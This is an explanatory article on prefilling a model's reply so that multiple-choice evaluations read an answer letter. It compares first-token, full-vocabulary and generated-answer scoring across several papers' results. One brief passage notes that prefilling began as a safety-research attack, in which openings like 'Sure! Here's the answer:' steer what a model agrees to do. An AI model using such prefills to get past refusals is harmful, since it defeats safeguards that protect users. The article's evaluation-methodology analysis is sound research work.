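# Prefilling a model's reply to force an answer letter in multiple-choice tests, and its effect on measured accuracy

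## How a multiple-choice score is read from a language model, and where a prefill goes

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply, which the model then continues. In multiple-choice testing, an evaluator might open the reply with "The correct option is:" so that an answer letter naturally comes next. Prefilling doesn't change the model itself, yet measured accuracy often rises. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average gain of 25.9 percentage points for one model. Safety researchers studied prefilling first, as a way to change what a model agrees to do. Evaluators took it up later and disagree about how meaningful the higher score is. Some think the prefill corrects a faulty measurement. Others prefer to let the model write its answer and read that,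 and a third group wants evidence that the model was about to answer at all before trusting any such score.

### Tokens and probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the full text of one test prompt, which is 704 characters long, or 178 tokens for the model Qwen3-4B. In that model, the letter "A" is one token and the number "10" is two.

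Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) gives the formula, with $V$ for the vocabulary, $x$ for the text so far and $L(y;x)$ for the logit of token $y$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(L(y;x))}{\sum_{z \in V} \exp(L(z;x))}$$

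The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to one. Every token therefore gets some probability at every point in a text, even where it makes no sense. To produce a reply, a program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Under "greedy decoding", it always picks the most probable token.

An evaluator can get a model's answer to a multiple-choice question in two ways. The first, generated-answer scoring, lets the model write a reply and then extracts the chosen option from the text. This requires a rule for finding the choice and a decision about how to score replies in which the rule finds none; *Probabilities of Chat LLMs* counted those as wrong. The second compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token, without having the model write a reply. It takes a single run of the model per question and always returns a letter.

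### The "Answer:" convention

Much of the second method's popularity comes from MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used the benchmark to test GPT-3, a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text. Each prompt began with a line announcing multiple-choice questions on a subject, gave up to five solved examples, set out the new question and ended with "Answer: ". Hendrycks and colleagues then compared the model's probabilities for the tokens A, B, C and D and took the most probable letter as its answer. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent with the examples and about 37.7 per cent without them, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

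This is a fairly natural request for a base model. The prompt looks like a half-finished answer sheet on which a letter has followed "Answer:" five times already, so a letter is the most likely continuation. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a post by Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used public ranking of open models, gives some evidence that the method worked. Hugging Face ran eight models through the original MMLU code, which compares only the four letters, and through HELM, a Stanford evaluation suite that gives credit only if the model generates the correct letter. LLaMA-65B scored 0.636 by the first method and 0.637 by the second, and no model's two scores differed by more than 0.024. Several of the eight scored close to chance by both methods, so their agreement means little, but LLaMA-65B and LLaMA-30B scored well above chance, and each model's two scores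 were still within 0.001 of each other.

The choice of what to score did matter with a third program in the same comparison. This program compared the probabilities of whole answers, each made up of a letter and the text of its option, and LLaMA-65B's score fell to 0.488.

### What the chat template changes

Most models that people talk to are instruction-tuned, meaning that their developers trained a base model further on text in the form of conversations. Such a model still only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face explains in its programming guide *Chat templates*. Software follows a rule called the chat template to turn the conversation into one string, with special tokens that mark who is speaking. Templates differ even between models that share a base model, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes performance drastically worse. The string normally ends with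 a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Without it, the model may continue the user's message.

In the example in EleutherAI's *Chat Templates*, "Answer:" ends the user's turn and the marker for the model's reply comes after it. The next token therefore starts a new reply instead of continuing the text after "Answer:", and instruction-tuned models tend to open replies with sentences. The two Gemma models that Cappelletti and colleagues tested always began with "The". An evaluator who reads the letter probabilities at this point, as one would with a base model, may be reading them where the model would not produce a letter.

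Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details* describes separate MMLU procedures for base and instruction-tuned models. Meta compares the likelihoods of the answer letters after the standard prompt for base models, but asks instruction-tuned models to generate the letter. The generation limit is 10 tokens when the prompt contains five examples and 1,024 when the model reasons first.

The scored position is the point in the text where the evaluator reads the next-token probabilities. With a base model it comes directly after "Answer:", and with a chat template it comes directly after the marker that opens the reply. A prefill goes between that marker and the scored position, so that the text just before the scored position is again a cue for a letter.

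### The gen_prefix setting

The usual tool for such tests is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, open-source software from the non-profit lab EleutherAI. Its setting for a prefill is gen_prefix, which EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* defines as a string that the harness appends after the token opening the assistant's reply, or at the end of the prompt if there is no chat template. Take an invented question in the harness's default multiple-choice layout, which EleutherAI's *Prompt Formats* describes:

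```
Question: Which planet has the shortest year?
A. Venus
B. Mars
C. Mercury
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The question is the same in all three cases below. What differs is the text between "Answer:" and the scored position.

| Set-up | Text after "Answer:" | Last thing before the scored position |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no chat template | none | "Answer:" |
| Chat template, gen_prefix unset | end of the user's turn; marker that opens the reply | the marker |
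| Chat template, gen_prefix set to "The answer is: " | end of the user's turn; marker that opens the reply; "The answer is: " | the prefill |

Unlike a prefill, an instruction such as "reply with the letter only" goes into the user's turn, and the scored position stays at the start of the reply.

The prefill also can't end with an end-of-message marker. Chat templates usually add one to each message, which would give the model a finished reply instead of one to continue. Hugging Face's software has an option, continue_final_message, that strips the closing tokens from the last message. It returns an error if the programmer also asks for a new reply to begin.

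EleutherAI's harness supports multiple-choice scoring only through interfaces that accept a raw string of text, not through chat interfaces that accept a list of messages. Whether a given commercial model permits a prefill is a separate question. The harness also has a feature for assembling prompts from ready-made layouts, for which EleutherAI describes gen_prefix as applying only to generation. Printing the final string and checking how it ends would help anyone who combines that feature with letter probabilities.

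A model can also write the same cue itself, without a prefill. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) drew answer probabilities from 13 models. Non-reasoning models generated a single token, and the probabilities came from that position. Reasoning models could write up to 512 tokens and were told to end with "Answer: X", and the probabilities came from the position after "Answer:".

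### Four measures at one position

Let $c$ be everything before the scored position, including the chat template's markers and any prefill, and let $p(t \mid c)$ be the probability that token $t$ comes next. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of permitted labels, such as A to D, and let $y_i$ be the correct label for question $i$ out of $n$. For simplicity, we assume each label is a single token. The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise.

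The restricted first-token score looks only at the labels. It takes the most probable one as the model's answer and counts how often that answer is right:

$$\hat{a}(c) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \mid c), \qquad \text{restricted score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{a}(c_i) = y_i]$$

Papers often call this method first-token probability, or FTP. It conveniently always yields an answer, but it does so even when the model gives all four letters a low probability. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) reports that the combined probability of the four letters was often extremely low, and calls it "concerning to force a choice" in such cases.

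Two other measures drop the restriction and look at the single most probable token in the whole vocabulary, $\hat{t}(c) = \arg\max_{t \in V} p(t \mid c)$. Full-vocabulary accuracy is the share of questions on which that token is the correct label. The first-token validity rate is the share on which it is any permitted label, right or wrong:

$$\text{full-vocabulary accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{t}(c_i) = y_i], \qquad \text{validity rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{t}(c_i) \in \mathcal{A}]$$

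Definitions of "valid" vary slightly. Cappelletti and colleagues, for instance, accept a label preceded by up to two spaces or line breaks.

For the same text and labels, full-vocabulary accuracy cannot exceed either the restricted score or the validity rate. Whenever the correct label is the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, the answer is valid and the label is also more probable than the other three. LLaMA-65B's full-vocabulary score under HELM (0.637) can be higher than its restricted score under the original code (0.636) because the two programs word their prompts slightly differently.

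The fourth measure, option mass, is the total probability on the labels for one question. Guo and colleagues define it in terms of first tokens, so that it also covers options longer than one token. If $t_1(o \mid c)$ is the first token of option $o$ when the option continues the text $c$, then

$$\mu(c) = \sum_{t \in T(c)} p(t \mid c), \qquad T(c) = \{\, t_1(o \mid c) : o \in \mathcal{A} \,\}$$

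$T(c)$ is a set, so a first token that several options share counts once. In one of their tests on Qwen3-4B, with a space in front of each of five numerical options, summing over the options gave a median "probability" of 4.985, while counting each distinct token once gave 0.997.

A high option mass does not guarantee a valid first token. If four labels each have a probability of 0.15, the option mass is 0.60, but "The" at 0.40 is still the most probable token. A label can also be the most probable token when the option mass is low, for example at 0.20 if the remaining probability is spread thinly over many tokens.

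Option mass has an older relative. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, summed the probabilities of the complete answer strings. They were studying synonyms: a model might put probability on "bath" when the listed option is "whirlpool bath", and the option would then look less likely than it should. Their definition yields a useful test of when the probability outside the options could change the result. Write $\hat{a}$ for the leading option and $a_2$ for the runner-up. The outside probability cannot reverse their order if

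$$1 - \mu(c) < p(\hat{a} \mid c) - p(a_2 \mid c)$$

In their example, the leading option has a probability of 0.55 and the runner-up has 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to the runner-up, it would have only 0.45.

Cappelletti and colleagues name two kinds of failure at the first token. First-token misalignment means that the most probable token is not a permitted label, as when a reply starts "I believe the answer is A". "Misalignment" here does not refer to a model's goals or values. First-token misinterpretation means that the first token looks like a label but does not state the choice, as in "A possible answer could be C".

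### An invented example

Suppose a model is asked the planet question above, whose correct answer is C. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Without a prefill | With a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.90 | within "all others" |
| "A" | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I" | 0.03 | within "all others" |
| "C" | 0.004 | 0.80 |
| "B" | 0.002 | 0.10 |
| "D" | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| All others | 0.013 | 0.02 |

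With a single question, each of the three rates is either 0 or 1.

| Measure | Without a prefill | With a prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | A | C |
| Restricted first-token score | 0 | 1 |
| Most probable token of all | "The" | "C" |
| Full-vocabulary accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| First-token validity rate | 0 | 1 |
| Option mass | 0.05 + 0.004 + 0.002 + 0.001 = 0.057 | 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.98 |

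Without the prefill, the model is about to write "The", a case of first-token misalignment. The restricted method ignores that and returns A, which is wrong. But "A" owes its 0.05 to English grammar. It is an article as well as a label, and a reply could perfectly well open with "A good way to approach this is". Guo and colleagues met the same ambiguity in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not count the article as an answer letter. Among B, C and D, which cannot easily open an English sentence, the correct letter is already ahead, though at 0.004 that is slender evidence of anything. ("I" would cause similar trouble in a test with nine or more options.)

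Many evaluations also rescale the label probabilities to sum to one, as *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* does. Here, A becomes 0.05 / 0.057, or about 0.88, and C becomes about 0.07, so a reader who saw only the rescaled figures would think the model was confidently wrong. Option mass reveals the problem, because 94.3 per cent of the probability lies outside the labels. The test from Wiegreffe and colleagues also detects it, because the outside probability of 0.943 is far larger than the gap of 0.046 between A and C.

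With the prefill, "A" still has a probability of 0.05, but an article is unlikely after "The answer is:", so this figure now mostly reflects support for Venus. C has 0.80, which is 0.70 more than B. Only 0.02 falls outside the labels, so rescaling raises C only slightly, to about 0.82.

However, the two columns measure different quantities. The first gives the probability that C is the first token of the reply, and the second gives the probability that C comes next after opening words chosen by the evaluator. If the model had written "The" and continued on its own, it might have chosen C, chosen B, or refused to choose, and neither column shows which.

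Without a prefill, the error would not average out over a long test. If the model's tendency to begin with the article "A" made that letter the most probable of the four on every question, the restricted method would record A every time. With correct answers spread evenly over the four letters, the model would score 25 per cent however much it knew about planets, and even its correct marks would come from the article rather than from choosing answer A.

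## The case for prefilling: it recovers answers that the bare first token misses

In the planet example, the model may have had the right answer, and the evaluator looked for it in the wrong place. Cappelletti and colleagues think this fault is common in multiple-choice testing and that a prefill corrects it. On this view, the higher score with a prefill is the better measurement, because the score without one partly reflects how the model tends to open its replies. They first made this case in May 2025, and a later revision added a benchmark and, more importantly, a comparison with a plain instruction.

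### Two failures and one remedy

Both failure modes occur when the model's reply would not normally begin with its answer. In first-token misalignment, the model is likely to start with some other token, so the answer letters share only the remaining probability.

First-token misinterpretation is harder to catch. An "A" that is really an article may well be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so even checking that the top token is an answer letter won't detect the error. Detecting it requires reading the words that follow.

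A prefill should help because it supplies the preamble. After "my answer is: ", the model is unlikely to write another preamble or to begin with the article "A", which could be mistaken for option A. Prefilling also adds almost no computing time.

The inserted words are the same for every question and name no option, so they give no hint about which letter is correct. If adding them raises accuracy by tens of points, the model could probably already pick out the extra correct answers.

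The technique comes from safety research, which uses openings such as "Sure! Here's the answer:", and the first version of the paper still had "Prefilling Attack" in its title. In both safety research and multiple-choice tests, prefilling relies on the model continuing the inserted words as though it had written them.

### How the comparison worked

Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned open models from 2023 and 2024, with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Zephyr-7B, Phi-4-14B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B.

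The 14 benchmarks test a range of subjects and skills. MMLU tests general knowledge, SciQ and the two parts of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) test science, and MathQA tests mathematics. RACE and OpenBookQA test comprehension, and LogiQA uses logic questions from civil service exams. Social IQa, Moral Stories and CommonsenseQA test everyday and moral judgement. In Story Cloze and HellaSwag, the model picks the best continuation of a text. MC-TACO has questions about time and causation in short passages.

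The evaluator ran each model on each benchmark in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the prompt contained a general instruction, the question and the options, and the evaluator computed the restricted first-token score at the start of the reply. The second set-up added "Please answer only with" and the list of labels to the prompt. The third used the plain prompt but began the reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ". The scoring method was the same in all three.

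They chose that prefill after it did well across models and benchmarks in preliminary trials, and they don't describe a similar search for the best instruction. This may have given the prefill a small advantage, though its average over ten wordings was generally close to the default's.

### Average gains, and what lies under them

The prefill raised every model's average. Cappelletti and colleagues report these averages only for the prefill; the averages for the instruction below are calculated from their scores on the individual benchmarks. All figures are changes in percentage points from the plain set-up.

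| Model | With the instruction | With the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +23.1 | +25.9 |
| Gemma-7B | +8.0 | +14.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | not computed | +7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 | +6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | not computed | +3.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | −4.1 | +3.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B | −1.2 | +2.4 |
| Ministral-8B | −4.0 | +1.8 |

Two instruction averages are missing because the paper appears to swap Phi-4-14B's and Zephyr-7B's scores on RACE, ARC-Easy and LogiQA in some rows. On the other eleven benchmarks, Phi-4-14B gained 5.5 points from the instruction and 9.0 from the prefill. Zephyr-7B lost 0.8 points from the instruction and gained 3.3 from the prefill.

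Across eight models and 14 benchmarks, the prefilled score is higher in 100 of the 112 model-benchmark pairs, equal in five and lower in seven. Four of the seven falls are smaller than half a point, and two are 2.2 points. Cappelletti and colleagues describe the improvements as consistent across all models and datasets, which is nearly right. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point in either direction mean little.

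The seventh fall is much larger. With the prefill, Gemma-7B drops from 77.5 to 64.3 on Moral Stories, and even its average over ten wordings stays below 77.5. The plain instruction lowers the score almost as much, to 65.7, so the cause is probably not specific to prefilling. Still, a prefill can evidently lower a score by a lot as well as raise it.

| Model and benchmark | Plain | Instruction | Prefill |
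|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, SciQ | 31.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, MMLU | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Gemma-7B, Social IQa | 34.2 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, HellaSwag | 51.6 | 52.6 | 76.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B, MMLU | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MC-TACO | 82.1 | 89.7 | 82.5 |
| Gemma-7B, Moral Stories | 77.5 | 65.7 | 64.3 |

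The gains also vary widely across benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Mistral-Nemo-12B's gain of 24.8 points on HellaSwag accounts for more than half of its total gain, and without that benchmark its average gain would be 1.3 points instead of 3.0. Qwen-2-7B's median change is less than half a point. For most of these models, a prefill has a modest effect on most benchmarks and produces a large gain on one or two.

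### Why the Gemma models gained so much

The two Gemma models provide the clearest support for prefilling. Without a prefill, both always open with "The", so their first-token validity rate was 0 per cent on all four benchmarks in Cappelletti and colleagues' full-vocabulary analysis. The restricted method was therefore ranking four letters that were all less probable than "The".

That ranking still reflected the right answer much better on some tests than on others. In the plain set-up, Gemma-2-9B scored 97.6 on Story Cloze but only 33.9 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. With the prefill, its MMLU score rose to 72.1 and its SciQ score rose from 31.8 to 98.3. An evaluator who saw only the plain SciQ score might have wrongly concluded that the model knows little school science.

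The other models had milder versions of the same trouble. These are the results on MMLU, in per cent:

| Model | Validity rate, plain | Validity rate, prefill | Full-vocabulary accuracy, plain | Full-vocabulary accuracy, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 6.4 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 61.7 | 66.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.8 | 89.9 | 38.4 | 52.9 |
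| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 21.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 | 56.4 | 0.0 | 34.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1 | 55.3 | 27.1 | 41.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 8.9 | 37.0 |

With the prefill, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable token was a label on nearly all MMLU questions, up from fewer than one in ten without it. The prefill also reduced first-token misalignment in Phi-4-14B, but that model's most probable token was still not a label on 58.8 per cent of the questions. Its restricted MMLU score of 79.7, the highest of the eight models, is therefore based largely on questions where it would most likely have written something else.

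Prefilling raised both full-vocabulary accuracy and the validity rate in 30 of the 32 pairs of model and benchmark, which covered MMLU, OpenBookQA, Social IQa and SciQ. The two exceptions were both on Social IQa. Ministral-8B's full-vocabulary accuracy fell from 71.9 to 56.7 and its validity rate from 94.3 to 71.5, so the prefill made this model less likely to begin with a label. Mistral-Nemo-12B's accuracy fell from 44.5 to 42.8 and its validity rate from 56.5 to 53.9. Both models' restricted scores on Social IQa rose slightly, so those scores alone would not have shown these declines.

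Prefilling can also leave the restricted score almost unchanged. On SciQ, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's validity rate from 2.4 to 100 per cent and its full-vocabulary accuracy from 2.2 to 96.9 per cent, but its restricted score only from 97.1 to 98.3 per cent. Even without the prefill, the model usually ranked the correct letter above the other options, but it ranked the letters far below the word it was about to write. A low validity rate is a warning that the restricted score may be wrong, though in this case it wasn't.

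The full-vocabulary and restricted figures may not come from exactly the same procedure. With the prefill, Qwen-2-7B's full-vocabulary accuracy on SciQ (98.0) is higher than its restricted score (97.4), which could not happen if both used the same text and labels. Accepting labels with spaces or line breaks in front might explain the difference.

### What a plain instruction achieves

The first version of the paper compared the prefill only with the plain set-up, on 13 benchmarks, and reported a gain of 27.2 points for Gemma-2-9B. It left open whether simply asking for a letter would stop a model from starting its reply with "The".

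For Gemma-2-9B, asking for a letter works nearly as well as prefilling. The instruction yields 23.1 of the 25.9 points that prefilling gains, and on SciQ the two methods are 0.2 points apart. Most of the gain therefore reflects how poorly the bare first token captures the model's answer, and any reasonable way of eliciting a letter would recover it. Quoting the full 25.9 points as the advantage of prefilling over good prompting would be a mistake.

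The comparison favours the prefill more clearly with the other models. The instruction adds less than a point to Llama-3.1-8B's average and lowers the averages of Qwen-2-7B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. One plausible reason is that an instruction doesn't change the scored position, so it works only if the model complies at once. Cappelletti and colleagues don't report validity rates for the instruction, so readers can't check how often the models complied. They also don't report a run that combines the instruction with the prefill, which many evaluators would probably try first.

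Some of the scores with the instruction look strange. On MathQA, six of the eight models have the same score with the instruction as without it, and the other two differ by 0.1. Since the same instruction changed most other scores by a point or more, it may not have reached the models on this benchmark. On ARC-Easy, the instruction lowers the scores of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B by 11.5 to 20.2 points, far more than on most other benchmarks. These two benchmarks inflate the prefill's lead over the instruction. One example that Cappelletti and colleagues use to show that prefilling is better comes from MathQA, where Phi-4-14B scored 45.0 with the prefill and 24.9 with the instruction.

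Without both benchmarks and the two models whose scores may be swapped, the prefill still gives a higher average score than the instruction for each of the six remaining models. The margin ranges from 1.4 points for Gemma-2-9B to 6.7 for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

However, the instruction scores higher than the prefill in nine pairs of model and benchmark, excluding the scores that look swapped. Llama-3.1-8B scores 89.7 on MC-TACO with the instruction and 82.5 with the prefill. The corresponding scores are 91.6 and 87.3 for Gemma-2-9B on Moral Stories, and 40.0 and 36.1 for Zephyr-7B on HellaSwag. An evaluator who can do a few trial runs has good reason to try both.

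### Does the letter state a choice?

A higher validity rate shows that first-token misalignment has become rarer. It cannot show the same for misinterpretation, because the article "A" counts as valid. To get at this, Cappelletti and colleagues looked at the token after the label. If the label states a choice, the model should stop or go on in some predictable way, for instance with a full stop. If it is an ordinary word, almost anything might follow. Their measure, continuation diversity, is

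$$\text{CD} = \frac{S}{\text{validity rate}}$$

where $S$ is the number of different second tokens that follow a valid first token. Lower values are supposed to mean fewer misinterpretations.

The measure fell in all twelve comparisons that they report, which cover four models and three benchmarks. On MMLU, Phi-4-14B went from 7.86 to 0.10 and Llama-3.1-8B from 4.38 to 0.05. Cappelletti and colleagues write that a value near or above 1 means about as many different second tokens as valid replies, or more. But each valid reply has only one second token, so the number of different ones can never exceed the number of valid replies. Most of the figures make sense only if the validity rate enters the formula as a percentage. Multiplying back then gives a rough value for $S$:

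| Model, on MMLU | CD, plain | CD, prefill | Implied S, plain | Implied S, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 7.86 | 0.10 | about 84 | about 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.38 | 0.05 | about 42 | about 5 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.30 | 0.04 | about 26 | about 4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.19 | 0.09 | about 5 | about 6 |

For three of the models, the variety really did shrink. This is decent evidence that their labels had sometimes been ordinary words and no longer were. Mistral-Nemo-12B's variety hardly changed, and its score halved only because the validity rate in the denominator doubled. Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ is the extreme case. Its continuation diversity fell from 0.42 to 0.01, a drop of some 98 per cent, although $S$ was apparently 1 both times. (Not every figure fits this reading: Mistral-Nemo-12B's plain result on SciQ would imply less than one second token.)

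The measure is indirect. It counts kinds of continuation, not how often each occurs, so a model that wrote "A possible" on a thousand questions would add only one to $S$. A more direct check would be to read a sample of the replies and count how often "A" is an article.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. Cappelletti and colleagues used three measures to check the calibration of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2-7B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Phi-4-14B on the same four benchmarks as before. Lower scores mean better calibration on all three measures.

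Adaptive calibration error takes each option letter in turn, sorts all the probabilities that the model gave it, and divides them into groups of equal size. Within each group, it compares the average probability with the share of questions on which that letter was correct. With $K$ letters and $R$ groups per letter, it averages the gaps:

$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\text{acc}(r,k)-\text{conf}(r,k)\right|$$

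The other two measures look at $p_i$, the probability that the model gave to the correct option on question $i$. The Brier score squares its distance from 1, and log loss takes its negative logarithm:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)^2, \qquad \text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

A correct option with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the Brier sum and 0.22 to the log loss sum. With a probability of 0.01, it adds 0.98 and 4.61, so log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

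The prefill improved 46 of the 48 results. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B's adaptive calibration error fell from 0.206 to 0.129 and its log loss from 0.815 to 0.616. The two exceptions are Brier scores, which the paper gives on a scale of 0 to 100. Mistral-Nemo-12B's score rose from 45.9 to 46.3 on OpenBookQA, and Phi-4-14B's rose from 36.4 to 36.6 on MMLU. Both increases are tiny, but they contradict the paper's statement that the prefill lowered every measure in every case.

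Brier score and log loss depend on accuracy as well as calibration, so the higher accuracy explains some of their improvement, but not all of it. Llama-3.1-8B's Brier score on Social IQa dropped from 28.4 to 19.2 while its restricted score rose by only 1.4 points, which suggests that its probabilities became more informative.

Cappelletti and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the models becoming less overconfident in their wrong answers. That doesn't fit the OpenBookQA results very well. With the prefill, Llama-3.1-8B answers 84.8 per cent of the questions correctly but still has a Brier score of 45.5. Each wrong answer can add at most 1 before the average is multiplied by 100, so the 15.2 per cent of answers that are wrong contribute no more than 15.2 points. The other 30 or more must come from questions that the model got right while giving the correct option a low probability. The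 model's main fault on this benchmark is underconfidence, most of which remains with the prefill.

The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. The first version of the paper used expected calibration error, which uses only the probability of the option that the model chose. Llama-3.1-8B's error on OpenBookQA fell only from 45.7 to 44.4 per cent by that measure, but from 44.4 to 25.2 per cent by adaptive calibration error, which also includes the options that the model rejected.

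### Evidence from other groups

Other researchers have given stronger evidence that the bare first token misses answers than that prefilling recovers them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. When the model wrote out its answer, it scored 77.2 per cent without solved examples and 75.2 with five. Comparing letter probabilities after a prompt with five examples and no chat template gave 75.8. Comparing them at the first position after a chat template gave 21.1, which is below chance. The weights and questions were the same each time, so a gap this large is very unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge.

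The damage varied by model, as did the prefill's gains. Verma found a 12.6-point gap between generated answers and letter probabilities measured after the template for Llama-3.1-8B, and a 1.6-point gap for Mistral-7B, but did not establish why the gaps differed. None of these runs included a prefill.

A study of models that take images as well as text comes closer to showing that a model's internal state can contain the correct answer even when its letter probabilities favour a wrong one. Li, Qiu and Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Instructions Can Break Answer Decoding in Vision-Language Models*, added "Let me think step by step." to the end of the prompt but read the letter probabilities before the model wrote any reasoning. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the ScienceQA benchmark fell from 80.76 to 45.48 per cent, and it chose the first option 94 per cent of the time. A linear probe, a small classifier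 trained to predict the correct option from the model's internal state at that same position, reached 78.94 per cent, compared with 75.24 per cent when the model wrote out its reasoning.

A probe shows what a trained classifier can extract from a model, which may be more than the model itself would use. Still, both the probe and the written answers indicate that the model retained the information. Li and colleagues found that the prompt's exact ending also mattered. Prompts ending in "Answer:" did well under immediate scoring, while "Reasoning:" lowered the score by 3.58 points and phrases that invited a long explanation lowered it by about 28 to 35. On another benchmark, MMBench, however, the step-by-step phrase raised the same model's score by 5.80 points.

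The behaviour behind Gemma's zeros can also cause errors in scoring that uses generated text. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a scorer that marked a reply correct only if the reply, or its last line, began with the right letter. When a change of format led models to start with words such as "The", "Let" or "First", the scorer missed correct answers inside the prose.

Not all newer models have this problem. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) reports that its untrained baseline models put at most 0.7 per cent of their next-token probability outside the option letters, averaged over each test set, when the prompt contained the right chat and thinking markers. A prefill would have had almost no misalignment to correct. But a missing marker can bring the problem back. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) found that its prompt for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, stopped just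 before a marker that the model expects at the start of a reply. The labels received a probability of 0.000 even though the prompt asked for only a label, and the answers still looked plausible.

No one seems to have independently rerun the eight-model comparison yet, so the average gains rest on one group's work. Guo and colleagues came closest to testing prefilling as a fix. Their prefill raised the median option mass from below one half to above it in all nine models they scored, though on a forecasting task.

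In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested a general-purpose prefill, like the one Cappelletti and colleagues use, on open-ended factual questions, where the model must produce a name or phrase instead of a letter. It left Llama-3.1's accuracy unchanged. By contrast, inserting the first token of the correct answer corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors that 16 models made on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. The general-purpose prefill's lack of effect fits the case for prefilling. If such a prefill helped models recall facts, it should have raised accuracy here, but if it mainly puts the letter where the evaluator looks for it, it would have no effect on questions without letters.

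## The case for reading what the model writes

Cappelletti and colleagues treat a multiple-choice test as a way to find out which option a model favours. Other researchers want the test to predict what people will get when they use the model, which makes the reply the natural thing to score. Chatbot users see the reply, not the probability of the token "C", and they don't ordinarily write its first words. The reply may pick C, waver between C and D, or decline to choose. If a model scores 72 per cent with a prefill but would give only 60 per cent of users the right answer without one, the 60 per cent figure is what matters to those users. This is true whichever method gives the higher score, so the accuracy gains from prefilling don't refute this argument.

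### First tokens and written answers disagree

The view goes back largely to February 2024, when Wang, Ma and colleagues published *My Answer is C*. For each question, they compared the restricted first-token answer with the option the model chose in its written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models from 2023: three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct. The questions came from MMLU and from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center survey questions, from which they used 414 on public issues.

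On OpinionQA, the first-token answer differed from the written answer 66.2 per cent of the time for Llama-2-7B and 13.3 per cent for Llama-2-70B. Refusals explain part of this, because Llama-2-7B refused up to 51.4 per cent of the questions while the first-token method always returned a letter. But a considerable share of the mismatches did not involve refusals.

An obvious remedy is to ask for the letter first. Wang and colleagues tried increasingly strict instructions, from "select ONE of the listed options" to "start your answer with a single letter". Mismatches became rarer for five of the six models, but the gap didn't close. Showing the model a sample question that ended in "Answer: C" worked less well than the strictest instruction for five of the six. With that sample, Llama-2-70B's first-token answer was C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent under the strictest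 instruction, while its written answers stayed more evenly spread. (A prefill that names no letter avoids this particular trap.)

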